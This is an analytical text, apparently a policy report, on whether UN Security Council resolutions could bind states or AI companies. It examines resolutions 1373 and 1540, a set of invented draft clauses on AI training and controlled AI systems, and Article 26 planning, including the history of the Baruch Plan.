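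The Court held that it must establish case by case "for whom the Security Council intended to create binding legal obligations", and that the language of the resolution is an important indicator. It repeated the Namibia test and added that statements by Council members, related resolutions and later practice may help with interpretation. Resolution 1244 mostly gave tasks to UN members and UN officials. It demanded that the Kosovo Liberation Army and other armed groups stop their attacks and disarm, but it did not name Kosovo's political leaders, whom the Council had named in several resolutions the year before. The general phrase "all concerned" was not enough to bind them. The Court concluded, by 10 votes to 4, that the declaration had not violated international law.

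Social Europe's *Gaza* applies this reasoning to Hamas, since resolution 2728 called for "all parties" to respect the ceasefire. A future resolution could likewise address an AI company, but it would have to do so plainly. A phrase such as "all relevant stakeholders" would almost certainly not be enough.

Even if the Council named a company, the Court did not explain in its Kosovo opinion why an actor that never accepted the Charter must obey the Council. Companies, unlike states, have not agreed to Article 25. The Court's examples were also armed groups and political leaders in a conflict, not businesses.

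In practice, the Council acts on companies through the states that have power over them. It orders governments to forbid or prevent something, and companies must then obey the resulting national laws. Even when the Council names a company on a sanctions list, it relies on governments and the banks they regulate to freeze the company's assets.

In 1976 an American appeals court refused to stop the government's dealings with South Africa over seal furs from Namibia. The plaintiffs had relied on a Council resolution that endorsed the Namibia opinion. The court held that, even if the resolution bound the United States, it gave private citizens no rights they could enforce in court. A rival or a worried employee who tried to enforce a Council resolution against an AI company in an American court would probably fail for the same reason.

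The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 allows the US President to cut economic relations with foreign countries and their nationals when the Council calls for this under Article 41. That would cover an embargo on chips for a foreign project. It probably would not cover an order that an American company stop training a system at home, so the government would need another law. If it had none and Congress refused to pass one, the United States would breach its Charter obligations, but the company would have broken no American law.

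### One clause, written three ways

These invented Council drafts aim to stop the training of AI systems that their operators cannot reliably shut down, but they differ in legal force.

**Hortatory:** "*Urges* States to consider appropriate steps to discourage the training on their territory of AI systems that their operators cannot reliably shut down."

This wording would leave it ambiguous whether states are bound: "*Mindful* of the obligations of Member States under Article 25 of the Charter, *calls upon* all States to prevent the training on their territory of AI systems that their operators cannot reliably shut down."

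A resolution with this wording would bind states: "*Determining* that the training of AI systems that their operators cannot reliably shut down constitutes a threat to international peace and security, *acting* under Chapter VII of the Charter, *decides* that all States shall prohibit and prevent such training on their territory, and shall report to the Council within 90 days."

The Namibia test also looks beyond the wording, so the table supposes a debate and a background for each draft.

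| Part of the test | Hortatory | Ambiguous | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | "Urges" and "consider" leave the choice to states | "Calls upon" is unclear, but "prevent" sets a definite result | "Decides" and "shall" impose a duty with a deadline |
| Discussions (supposed) | Sponsors speak of voluntary action | Some members speak of a duty, others of a recommendation | Opponents object to the new legal burden |
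| Charter provisions | None | Article 25, in the preamble | Chapter VII |
| Circumstances (supposed) | First resolution on the subject | States ignored an earlier appeal | The Council also creates a committee to check compliance |
| Likely result | Recommendation | Open to dispute | Binding decision |

The ambiguous draft closely resembles the Namibia resolutions, and the International Court of Justice of 1971 might well have found it binding. The United States would not, on the view it took in 2024. Its opinion would matter more than the Court's, because it hosts several of the leading developers and would have to make them stop. Diplomats might choose this draft anyway, since Council members who disagree about its legal effect could still vote for it.

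The binding draft would impose a duty on every UN member, but each government would first decide what "reliably shut down" meant. A host government could report within the 90 days that none of its companies was training such a system. To prevent this, the drafters would need to add a technical definition or have someone other than the host government apply the phrase.

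## What do the counter-terrorism resolutions already require on new technology?

Every UN member already has some binding duties that bear on AI, because the Security Council's counter-terrorism resolutions cover terrorism of any kind. Most of these duties come from resolution 1373, adopted unanimously on 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks. The resolution cites Chapter VII and puts "decides" before its main duties, so those duties are clearly binding. Some lawyers still dispute whether the Council may legislate for all states in this way.

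### What resolution 1373 orders

Paragraph 1 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* requires states to prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts. They must criminalise wilfully providing or collecting funds with the intention or knowledge that the money will be used to carry out such acts. They must also freeze "without delay" the assets of people who commit, attempt or facilitate terrorist acts, and forbid anyone on their territory to make "funds, financial assets or economic resources or financial or other related services" available to those people.

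Paragraph 2 bars states from supporting anyone involved in terrorist acts, actively or passively, and requires them to suppress recruitment and eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. States must deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit attacks, and prevent such people from using a state's territory against other countries. They must also prosecute terrorists for serious offences, help one another obtain evidence, and control borders and identity papers.

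In paragraph 3 the Council only "calls upon" states to act, for instance by joining the anti-terrorism treaties. This paragraph contains the resolution's only reference to information technology, listing terrorists' "use of communications technologies" among the subjects on which states should share intelligence faster. Paragraphs 4 and 5 link terrorism to organised crime and declare terrorism contrary to the UN's purposes. Paragraph 6 sets up what became the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and calls on states to report to it within 90 days on what they have done.

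### How the committee checks on states

Since 2004 the committee has had a staff of experts, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate. The Directorate visits countries on the committee's behalf, often with specialists from bodies such as Interpol (Security Council Report, *December 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). It looks for gaps in how they carry out the resolutions, makes recommendations and helps arrange technical assistance. Its head told the Council in February 2026 that it had visited Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia in 2025 (United Nations, *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*). At seven visits a year, visiting all 193 UN members would take more than 27 years.

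Neither the committee nor the Directorate can punish a state that ignores a recommendation, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a state has ignored one. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who once worked at the Directorate, writes in the Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025) that the experts sometimes finish a report long after the visit, or never finish it, and that few reports are made public. Finland is one of the few states that have published their own. Private companies have almost no access to the reports, though they often have the tools needed to act on them. In 2021 the Council asked the Directorate to review the impact of its visits, but the review was still not public in November 2025.

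In December 2025, the Council renewed the Directorate's mandate until 5 January 2029. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), members argued only about the length of the extension and left the Directorate's tasks unchanged. The Directorate can study AI as an emerging trend, but the renewal gave it no new instruction to assess how states control AI.

### How technology entered the texts

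Resolution 1373 requires states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. Resolution 2370, adopted in 2017, built on that duty and condemned the flow of drones and drone parts to terrorist groups, but it mostly urged states to take further steps.

Resolution 2396, on terrorists who travel abroad to fight, was much more demanding. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council decided that states shall collect and analyse airline passenger data and build systems to collect biometric data, in compliance with human rights law. The resolution lists facial recognition as one possible example of biometric data. Facial recognition is a form of AI, so this is one of the few binding Council texts to touch on AI, and it encourages governments to use the technology.

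Resolution 2617 of December 2021 extended the Directorate's mandate for four years, after negotiations that covered drones and human rights. In October 2022, the Counter-Terrorism Committee held a special meeting in India on terrorists' use of new technology. At the end of the meeting, on 29 October, the committee unanimously adopted the Delhi Declaration (United Nations, *Security Council Counter-Terrorism Committee adopts Delhi Declaration*). The Declaration addresses the internet and social media, new payment and fundraising methods, and drones. According to the committee's website, the Declaration "provides non-binding guidance".

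The Declaration also promised a set of guiding principles for states. The Council welcomed it in a presidential statement that December and, as ThePrint reported, asked the committee to consider drafting the principles, again as non-binding guidance. The committee split the work into three:

- **Drones.** The committee issued the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles in December 2023.
- **New financial technologies.** The Algeria Guiding Principles followed in January 2025.
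- **Information and communication technologies.** Work had not begun by 30 November 2025, and no finished text is known as of late 2026.

AI would fit most naturally into the third set. Even if the committee completes it, states will be free to ignore it.

The Council issued another presidential statement on 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. It expressed deep concern about the growing use of new technologies for terrorist purposes and urged states to cooperate against it, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). The negotiations were reportedly tense, partly because of the wording on technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). It is unclear whether members agreed to name AI. The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists* quotes a Council press statement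 that names AI, but Xinhua's account of the presidential statement mentions only drones, the internet and other communications technologies.

### What the Council has heard about terrorists and AI

UN officials told the Council at least twice in 2026 that terrorists were already using AI. In February, Alexandre Zouev, then acting head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, said that AI and other technologies were increasingly fuelling radicalisation and recruitment, particularly of children and young people. Carmen Cantor, the Directorate's deputy head, said on 5 August that terrorist groups were using AI-enabled tools for propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and operations, according to Anadolu Agency's *UN warns ISIS remains 'resilient,' adapting to new technologies*.

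Two monitoring reports support them in general terms. The Secretary-General's twenty-third report on Islamic State, which the Council discussed at the August meeting, found that the group had continued to use AI, drones and digital platforms (United Nations, *Joint briefing to the Security Council on the twenty-third report*, 2026). The Monitoring Team, a group of experts that tracks Islamic State and al-Qaida for a sanctions committee, issued its 37th report in February. According to The Truth International, that report warned of militants in Afghanistan using AI and satellite communications.

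This is reasonable evidence that terrorists use AI, but it does little to show how much difference AI makes. The UN's summaries of the two briefings do not link AI to any particular attack or name any AI model or developer. "Operations" could mean anything from translating messages to choosing targets. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists attacks among the uses, but it groups AI with drones and the internet, so it is unclear which technology was used for which purpose.

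Other statements were warnings. In June 2026 Guterres said that emerging technologies were "super-charging" terrorism (IANS, *AI, digital platforms super-charging terrorist capabilities*). At a Council debate on 24 November, India's ambassador called the "potential misuse" of AI and other emerging technologies by terrorists a grave concern (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). No official is known to have told the Council that a terrorist group had used AI to make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

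### How far the existing duties reach AI

The Counter-Terrorism Committee is not known to have ruled on AI services, so this analysis applies the wording of the resolutions to hypothetical cases. Planning a bombing is the same offence whether the person uses a chatbot or a map, and states must prosecute it either way. It is less clear what the resolutions require of the people and companies that supply the AI.

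**Paying for a group's compute** is the clearest case. If a donor rents data-centre time so that a group can train a model to plan attacks, paragraph 1 requires states to criminalise the payment. If the model only writes recruitment posts, the donor could argue that the money did not go towards carrying out an attack. The Council largely closed this gap in resolution 2462 of 2019 by ordering states to criminalise the wilful funding of terrorist organisations or individual terrorists "for any purpose", even without a link to a specific attack.

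**Supplying a group with an AI service** is probably covered if the company knows who the customer is. The words "financial or other related services" could cover only services related to finance, which would exclude a language model. But access to a paid AI system has a market value, so it is arguably an "economic resource". The Council also took a broad view of that term in resolution 2368 of 2017, on sanctions against Islamic State and al-Qaida, where it confirmed that the asset freeze covers resources used to provide "Internet hosting or related services".

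It is much more doubtful that resolution 1373 applies to a free chatbot that a terrorist recruiter uses under a false name. The resolution does not require states to make AI companies check their customers' identities, and a company that is deceived has not acted wilfully. Governments may still press each other to do more. In February 2026 Russia urged the United States to keep satellite terminals such as Starlink's out of terrorists' hands, and it could make the same demand about American AI models.

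**Hosting a model** could mean renting a server to a terrorist group so that it can run its own model, or publishing model weights on a website for anyone to download. Renting the server is close to the internet hosting that the Council has already addressed. If the host government knew about the arrangement and let it continue, other states could accuse it of passive support and of letting terrorists use its territory. Publishing weights for anyone to download does not single out terrorists for help. A reading of "any form of support" that covered the website would also cover publishers of chemistry textbooks.

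Paragraph 2 also requires states to "take the necessary steps to prevent the commission of terrorist acts". A government could rely on this when ordering a developer to protect the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen. But the paragraph does not specify which steps are necessary, so it would be hard to show that a government had breached it by not asking for such protection.

The duties apply only to terrorism, so they do not cover a criminal gang that uses AI for ordinary fraud or a company that trains a system it cannot control.

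### The missing definition of terrorism

Resolution 1373 requires states to punish terrorism severely but does not define the term. It mentions human rights only once, in a paragraph on screening asylum seekers. Fink notes that the resolution has no expiry date and that the intrusive duties it imposes on states have drawn sustained criticism. Critics argue that it gave repressive governments an international justification for laws against their opponents.

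Governments still disagree about who is a terrorist. At the August 2026 meeting, the United States said it had designated 20 cartels and transnational crime groups as foreign terrorist organisations since January 2025, and named "violent left-wing extremists" among its priorities. Russia rejected the idea that extremism is a threat only when it is violent (United Nations, *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da'esh's Expansive, Adaptive Network*). In 2022 Russia's financial monitoring agency put Meta, which develops AI models, on its list of terrorists and extremists.

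The Council has tried to fix some of these problems. In 2003 it declared that counter-terrorism measures must comply with human rights law. In resolution 1566 of 2004, it described terrorist acts as offences under existing treaties, committed with intent to kill, seriously injure or take hostages, in order to terrorise people or coerce a government. It did not require states to write this description into their laws.

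The Directorate has also worked on the problem. Fink credits it with helping to spread the Madrid Guiding Principles of 2015 and their 2018 addendum, which encourage states to take human rights into account and work with civil society. In October 2025 the Directorate held a meeting with the UN human rights office on how the definition of terrorist acts relates to human rights law. Ireland had proposed in 2021 that the Directorate report on the practical steps it had taken to integrate human rights and gender into its work, but the Council left the proposal out of resolution 2617.

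The Directorate's work only partly answers the objection. It helps governments that want better laws and gives critics a standard to cite. But while states have been bound to punish terrorism since 2001, most of the Directorate's guidance on how to do so fairly is optional, so a government that prefers a vague law can ignore it, usually without the public learning what the Directorate advised.

This imbalance could affect far more people with AI, because a general-purpose system may have hundreds of millions of users. A government could call an opposition movement terrorist, cite resolution 1373, and order an AI company to cut off the movement's members or hand over their conversations. The company would have stronger grounds to refuse if the binding text defined terrorism and protected peaceful dissent.

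## What would a resolution 1540 for AI require?

Resolution 1373 obliges states to act against terrorists, whatever tools they use. Less than three years later, the Security Council applied the same method to a group of technologies. Resolution 1540 of 28 April 2004 orders every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. It is the closest model for a binding resolution on AI because it requires governments to control private parties without accusing any government of wrongdoing.

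### How the resolution came about

By the early 2000s, private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying goods and knowledge to governments that wanted weapons of mass destruction, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The best-known supplier was A. Q. Khan, a physicist who helped Pakistan build its bomb. His network sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries, some of which had no law against the trade. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from the network to Libya, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on television.

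The United States had proposed a resolution before the confession. On 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council to require states to criminalise proliferation, control exports and secure sensitive materials. The existing treaties had different memberships and mainly governed the conduct of states rather than smugglers. The United States had also launched the Proliferation Security Initiative that year to intercept suspicious shipments, but governments joined it voluntarily and only by invitation.

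The permanent members negotiated Resolution 1540 among themselves for months and gave the elected members a full draft only in late March 2004. China objected to language on intercepting ships, and the final text calls for "cooperative action" against trafficking instead. About fifty governments spoke at an open debate on 22 April. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*, critics said the draft dealt only with proliferation and neglected disarmament, and some feared that the Council would use it to justify sanctions on states that failed to comply. Six days later all fifteen members voted for the resolution, which contains no sanctions.

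### What it orders states to do

The full text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Acting under Chapter VII, the Council put "decides" before each of the three main duties:

1. States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
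2. States must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or using these weapons, and from helping or paying others to do so.
3. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons and "related materials". They must account for these items, secure them, police their borders and control exports, including the funds and transport that support an export.

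The wording on reporting and control lists is weaker. The Council only "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months to a new committee of all fifteen Council members. It also "calls upon" them, "when necessary", to draw up control lists, which are official lists of goods and technology that need an export licence.

A footnote to resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. It defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that are either covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or "included on national control lists".

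### How well it has worked

By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a first report and 157 had named a contact point, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). These figures mostly measure paperwork. Researchers who surveyed the contact points in 2020 reached 105 of them and received 34 replies. Many respondents said they found reporting difficult or were unsure of their role. According to the Stimson Center, 47 states have also submitted voluntary action plans.

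Progress on actual controls has been slower. The committee's 2016 review found that states had taken more measures since 2011 but that many still had gaps in securing materials. In Southeast Asia, six of ASEAN's eleven members had passed export control laws by March 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. The other five still had no such laws 22 years after the Council made export controls compulsory. Liberia last sent the committee a national report in 2013.

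Part of the explanation is that the committee has little power over states that fall short. Its Group of Experts has no agreed mandate to approach a government without an invitation, and it cannot tell a state which of the many duties to tackle first. The experts' proposals also need the committee's approval, and any member can block them by objecting. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants less oversight and complained in November 2025 that one member had kept them from attending regional meetings. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical guide for states, and the committee approved its first, a voluntary guide to export controls, in 2025.

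The Council has nevertheless kept extending the committee's mandate, most recently for ten years, to 30 November 2032 (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2663*). Members have found it harder to agree on the committee's work. In 2025 they rejected six versions of the annual work programme, and speakers at a Council meeting that August called for an end to the deadlock over the programme and the vacant expert posts (United Nations, *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*). Members accepted the first draft of the 2026 programme, but three of the nine expert posts were still vacant in March. Laura Navalta of the UK mission, which coordinated the talks on the programme, told UNODA that the draft deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. AI could easily become one of those subjects.

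The committee also started 2026 without a chair, because of a dispute about Iran. Council members approve the chairs of all their committees as a package, and China and Russia refused to accept a package that included the Iran sanctions committee, which they say no longer exists (Security Council Report, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The country holding the Council's monthly presidency therefore did the most urgent work of every committee. In August the ten elected members and the five about to join them publicly protested what they called the longest such delay in the Council's history (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). The committees still had no chairs on 17 September (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). On 1 December the Council could not agree on its programme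 for the month because of a proposed briefing by the chair of the Iran committee (allAfrica, *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General*). It is unclear whether the 1540 Committee had a chair by then.

An AI committee modelled on the 1540 committee could go most of a year without a chair because of a dispute unrelated to AI. States' duties under resolution 1540 apply whether or not its committee has a chair.

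### What it already covers

Resolution 1540 already covers some uses of AI. If a company knowingly uses AI to help a group design a pathogen as a weapon, it is assisting in the development of a biological weapon, which every state must prohibit by law. A government that lent the group its own AI system would breach its duty not to support non-state groups seeking such weapons. Neither conclusion depends on how the resolution treats AI as a technology.

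States must also secure AI systems and control their export if those systems count as "related materials". Almost any computer "could" help someone design a weapon, as the definition requires, so in practice an item counts only if a relevant treaty, arrangement or control list includes it.

Advanced AI chips pass this test in the United States, which has put them on its control list and cited weapons of mass destruction as one reason for tightening the rules in October 2022. But the footnote does not specify whose list counts. If one country's list counted for everyone, Washington could change the legal duties of 192 other states by amending its own regulations, which they would hardly accept. The more plausible reading is that each state must control what is on its own list. A state that has not listed AI chips would then have no duty to control them unless a relevant treaty or arrangement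 covered them.

Model weights are technology in the ordinary sense, but few governments have put them on their export control lists. The United States added the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, except those already public. In May a new administration announced it would rescind the rule. On the reading above, an American duty under resolution 1540 could appear and disappear within months without any action by the Council.

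Biological design tools, which are AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences, best fit the term "related materials" because their function is closest to weapons work. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which more than forty governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items, already lists some software for DNA synthesis machines, namely software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. That description would miss most design tools, which run on ordinary computers. The group also exempts technology in the public domain, and academic laboratories often publish their models for anyone to download.

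UN officials and governments are already discussing AI in connection with resolution 1540. Japan and the Philippines held a forum on export controls in Manila in March 2026, with AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as a central theme. British universities and the UN's disarmament office have run a project on new technologies since September 2025 (UNODA, *1540 TechHorizon Launched*). These discussions may persuade governments to add more AI items to their control lists, but they create no new duties.

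### An AI version, clause by clause

This invented draft follows the structure of resolution 1540:

1. "*Decides* that no State shall support, in any way, non-State actors that seek to use controlled AI systems to cause mass casualties;
2. *Decides* that all States shall adopt and enforce laws prohibiting any non-State actor from developing, acquiring or using a controlled AI system for that purpose;
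3. *Decides* that all States shall require holders of controlled AI systems to account for every copy of the model weights and protect them from theft, shall require providers of large-scale compute to verify their customers, and shall license exports of the relevant chips and weights;
4. *Decides* that all States shall report on these measures within six months to a Committee consisting of all members of the Council;
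5. *Decides* that none of these obligations shall alter the rights and obligations of States Parties to [treaty]."

The first two clauses carry over with little difficulty because they prohibit a purpose that no government defends. The fourth clause improves on resolution 1540 by making reports compulsory.

The blank in the fifth clause is a serious problem. Resolution 1540 names three treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its drafters could rely on the definitions and lists developed around them. No treaty defines a "controlled AI system". One option is a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials can check such a number before training begins, but developers keep getting the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold would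 gradually miss dangerous systems. The Council could instead define the item by what it can do, such as giving an amateur substantial help in making a pathogen. This is closer to the danger, but testers can assess a system's abilities only once it exists, and they may disagree.

The lack of an agreed list would not rule out such a resolution. The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of forbidden organisms, yet resolution 1540 applies to biological weapons. The convention's outright ban on those weapons matters more. In 2004 the Council was closing gaps in rules that most states had already accepted, whereas no general treaty restricts the training of powerful AI systems.

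The third clause depends on a holder being able to notice a loss. A nuclear plant can weigh its uranium and discover that some is missing, but if an intruder copies model weights, the original file stays where it was. States could require strong security against a first theft, but accounting would do little to reveal one, and no border guard would see the copy leave. Weights that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published can no longer be recalled. Export officials have some experience with electronic transfers, because regulators already try to control technical knowledge that people send by email. Officials from 29 countries discussed such transfers, among other subjects, at a seminar in Tokyo in February 2026.

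Checks on compute customers look more practical. The logistics company DHL told the 1540 Committee's experts in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against United Nations, American and European sanctions lists. A cloud company could run similar checks before renting out thousands of chips. Smaller customers could still evade these checks by splitting an order among several providers, so the companies would need a way to share information about their customers.

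The most awkward term is "non-State actor". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are private companies, so in everyday language they are non-state actors. The definition in resolution 1540 largely excludes companies that act with a government's authority, because the five recognised nuclear powers may lawfully have nuclear weapons, which private contractors help some of them build. If the Council copied the definition, a government could probably exempt an AI company by licensing it. An unlicensed company is harder to classify, since training a model may be legal without state authorisation.

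The definition would also be a poor fit for loss of control. An AI system is not naturally an "individual or entity", and its developer may have had no harmful purpose. To cover such cases, the Council would have to regulate the activity, whoever carried it out.

### A narrow version and a broad one

The Council could follow resolution 1540 closely and cover only AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, or it could require a licence for all training of advanced AI.

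| | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons | Misuse of any kind, and loss of control |
| Who must comply | Developers and hosts of systems with relevant abilities | Everyone who trains advanced AI |
| Main duties | Test for these abilities, restrict access, secure the weights | Obtain a licence before training, meet safety conditions |
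| Legal foundation | Resolution 1540 and two treaties banning the weapons | A new finding of a threat to the peace |
| Main weakness | Leaves loss of control untouched | No agreed standard for granting a licence |

The narrow version would hardly need a new structure. In paragraph 11 of resolution 1540, the Council said it intended to take "further decisions" if implementation required them. It could adopt a short resolution confirming that "related materials" include AI systems that can substantially help with biological or chemical weapons, whether or not those systems are on a national control list. The existing committee could oversee implementation, although Russia would probably object to giving the committee's experts more work.

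Even this modest text would affect the main developers. A general-purpose model that has learned a great deal of biology may be able to help with a pathogen, so a duty to restrict dangerous help would apply to ordinary commercial products. Open publication would be the hardest issue. A company that rents out access to its model can refuse a request or close an account, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. The Council would have to decide whether to make states ban publication of models above a certain level of ability. Omitting a ban would leave a large gap in the rule, but many governments and researchers who rely on open models would object to one.

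The case for the broad version is that companies can move. If only a few countries required licences, a developer could build its next data centre elsewhere, much as Khan's suppliers worked from places with weak export laws. A duty on all states to require licences would leave fewer countries without them. It would also cover well-intentioned developers whose systems were unsafe.

However, the value of a licence depends on its conditions. The Stimson Center notes that governments have disagreed for years about what "appropriate" and "effective" mean in resolution 1540, though sharing model laws has helped. For nuclear materials, they can consult decades of guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Safety tests for advanced AI are much less settled, so a government could license every applicant and still report compliance. The broad version would therefore need either detailed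 standards in the resolution or an independent body to set them. Without either, the narrow version would probably achieve more.

### May the Council make laws for everyone?

Both versions would revive an argument about the Council's role. For most of its history, the Council gave orders about specific crises, but in 2001 and 2004 it imposed general duties on all states, with no end date and no link to a particular conflict. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, identified this change in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), a paper on resolution 1373. He thought the new power could benefit the world if the Council used it prudently, because treaty-making had become too slow for urgent problems.

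Many governments disagreed when the United States proposed to use the method again. India, which had no seat on the Council in 2004, complained that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" It also said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. Indonesia argued that states take on legal obligations voluntarily, normally by joining treaties. Pakistan, an elected member, voted for the resolution but said that the Council could not legislate for the world, and that a body where five nuclear-armed states held vetoes was the wrong one to oversee non-proliferation.

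One answer to the objection about consent is that every UN member agreed to Article 25 when it joined. Critics reply that states agreed to obey the Council in a crisis and never gave it a general power to write laws. The legal scholar Matthew Happold made a similar argument in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003), concluding that the Council had exceeded its powers by imposing open-ended duties in response to an abstract threat.

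Stefan Talmon argued in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) that the Charter lets the Council adopt general rules, but only to deal with a threat to the peace, and only if the duties they impose are necessary and proportionate. Articles 39 and 41 support him, since neither limits the Council to a single country or conflict. Algeria, an elected member of the Council in 2004, did not think the Charter gave the Council a general mandate to legislate, but it accepted resolution 1540 because it considered the threat urgent and saw no binding rules that dealt with it. A treaty would have taken years, and smugglers could have moved to whichever countries stayed out.

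Governments' later conduct favours the supporters. Almost all of them have reported to the committee, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. In February 2026 it trained officials from nine other countries in carrying out resolution 1540. This is good evidence that states have accepted the resolution, but weaker evidence that they would accept Council legislation on another subject, because hardly any of them wanted private groups to have such weapons even before the resolution.

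The narrow AI mandate would pass Talmon's test fairly easily, because it would serve prohibitions that most states have accepted by treaty and governments could see why each duty was needed. The argument from urgency and legal gaps would be weaker for the broad mandate. States may have left the gap because they want to develop AI freely, and the Council would be making the basic policy choice for them. Proportionality would also be hard to show if a licence requirement applied to thousands of harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones, so the licensing threshold would have to be high.

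Pakistan's complaint about the permanent members would apply more strongly to AI. The United States and China host most of the leading developers and could use licensing to protect their lead. States without such companies would have to accept limits on an industry they had not yet had the chance to build. The sponsors could partly address this objection by consulting the General Assembly before the vote and guaranteeing access to AI for peaceful uses. They could also make the duties expire after, say, three years unless the Council renewed them, which would give governments time to negotiate a treaty. However, a single permanent member could then end the whole system by vetoing the renewal.

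## Could the Council plan limits on military AI under Article 26?

Resolution 1540 covers private groups and leaves governments' own arsenals to treaties. Article 26 of the Charter covers those arsenals, making the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. The Council could use Article 26 without first finding a threat to the peace, but has hardly used it since the 1940s.

### What Article 26 allows

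Article 26 makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans "for the establishment of a system for the regulation of armaments" and submitting them to UN members. The aim is to keep the peace with "the least diversion for armaments" of the world's people and wealth.

Under that last phrase, the Council writes a plan and each government chooses whether to accept it. Even on the broad view of Article 25 that the International Court of Justice took in the Namibia case, the plan would not bind anyone by itself, because it is a proposal and not a decision. It would become law if states turned it into a treaty. The Council could also order part of it separately, most likely under Chapter VII, which would require an Article 39 determination.

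Urbina (2008) wrote in *Letter dated 10 November 2008 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica* that the General Assembly would approve the Council's plans. The Charter does not require this, though Article 11 lets the Assembly consider disarmament principles and make recommendations about them. An Assembly vote would show how much support a plan had, but would not bind the governments that opposed it.

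Article 26 also directs the Council to work with the Military Staff Committee. Under Article 47, this committee consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, and advises the Council on matters including "the regulation of armaments and possible disarmament". The founders expected it mainly to help direct UN forces, but states never supplied those forces, so the committee, which Urbina called "all too obscure", has had little to do.

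The committee would have a conflict of interest on AI, since officers from five of the leading military powers would be helping to limit their own countries' weapons. But they know how their forces use AI, and their governments would be unlikely to accept a plan that the officers had rejected. The Council could give the drafting to another body, as it did in 1947, when it chose a commission of government representatives that could propose studies for the Military Staff Committee.

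### Why the Council stopped planning

Governments signed the Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test. In January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, with the Council's members and Canada as its members. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals on sharing scientific information, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating weapons of mass destruction and inspecting for violations.

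The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan that June. In his speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew.

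Baruch also wanted to suspend the veto on this one subject. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He thought enforcement had to be fast, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months. The speech was well received, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

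Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. Only the United States had atomic weapons, and it would not give them up until it was satisfied with the controls. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first.

This dispute over the order of steps was probably as damaging as the veto clause. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest a deeper problem was that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted an agreement was possible or even desirable. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution approving the plan that most of the commission had come to support. The commission adjourned indefinitely in 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test.

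The Council had meanwhile tried to regulate other weapons. Resolution 18 of 13 February 1947 created a Commission for Conventional Armaments and gave it up to three months to propose general reductions and safeguards. Nearly five months later, the Council was still approving the commission's plan of work. The Soviet Union wanted immediate cuts, while the United States first wanted a working system of collective security. In Resolution 77 of 11 October 1949, the Council merely sent the commission's report to the General Assembly "for its information". The Soviet Union walked out in 1950 over who should represent China, and the Council dissolved the commission in 1952.

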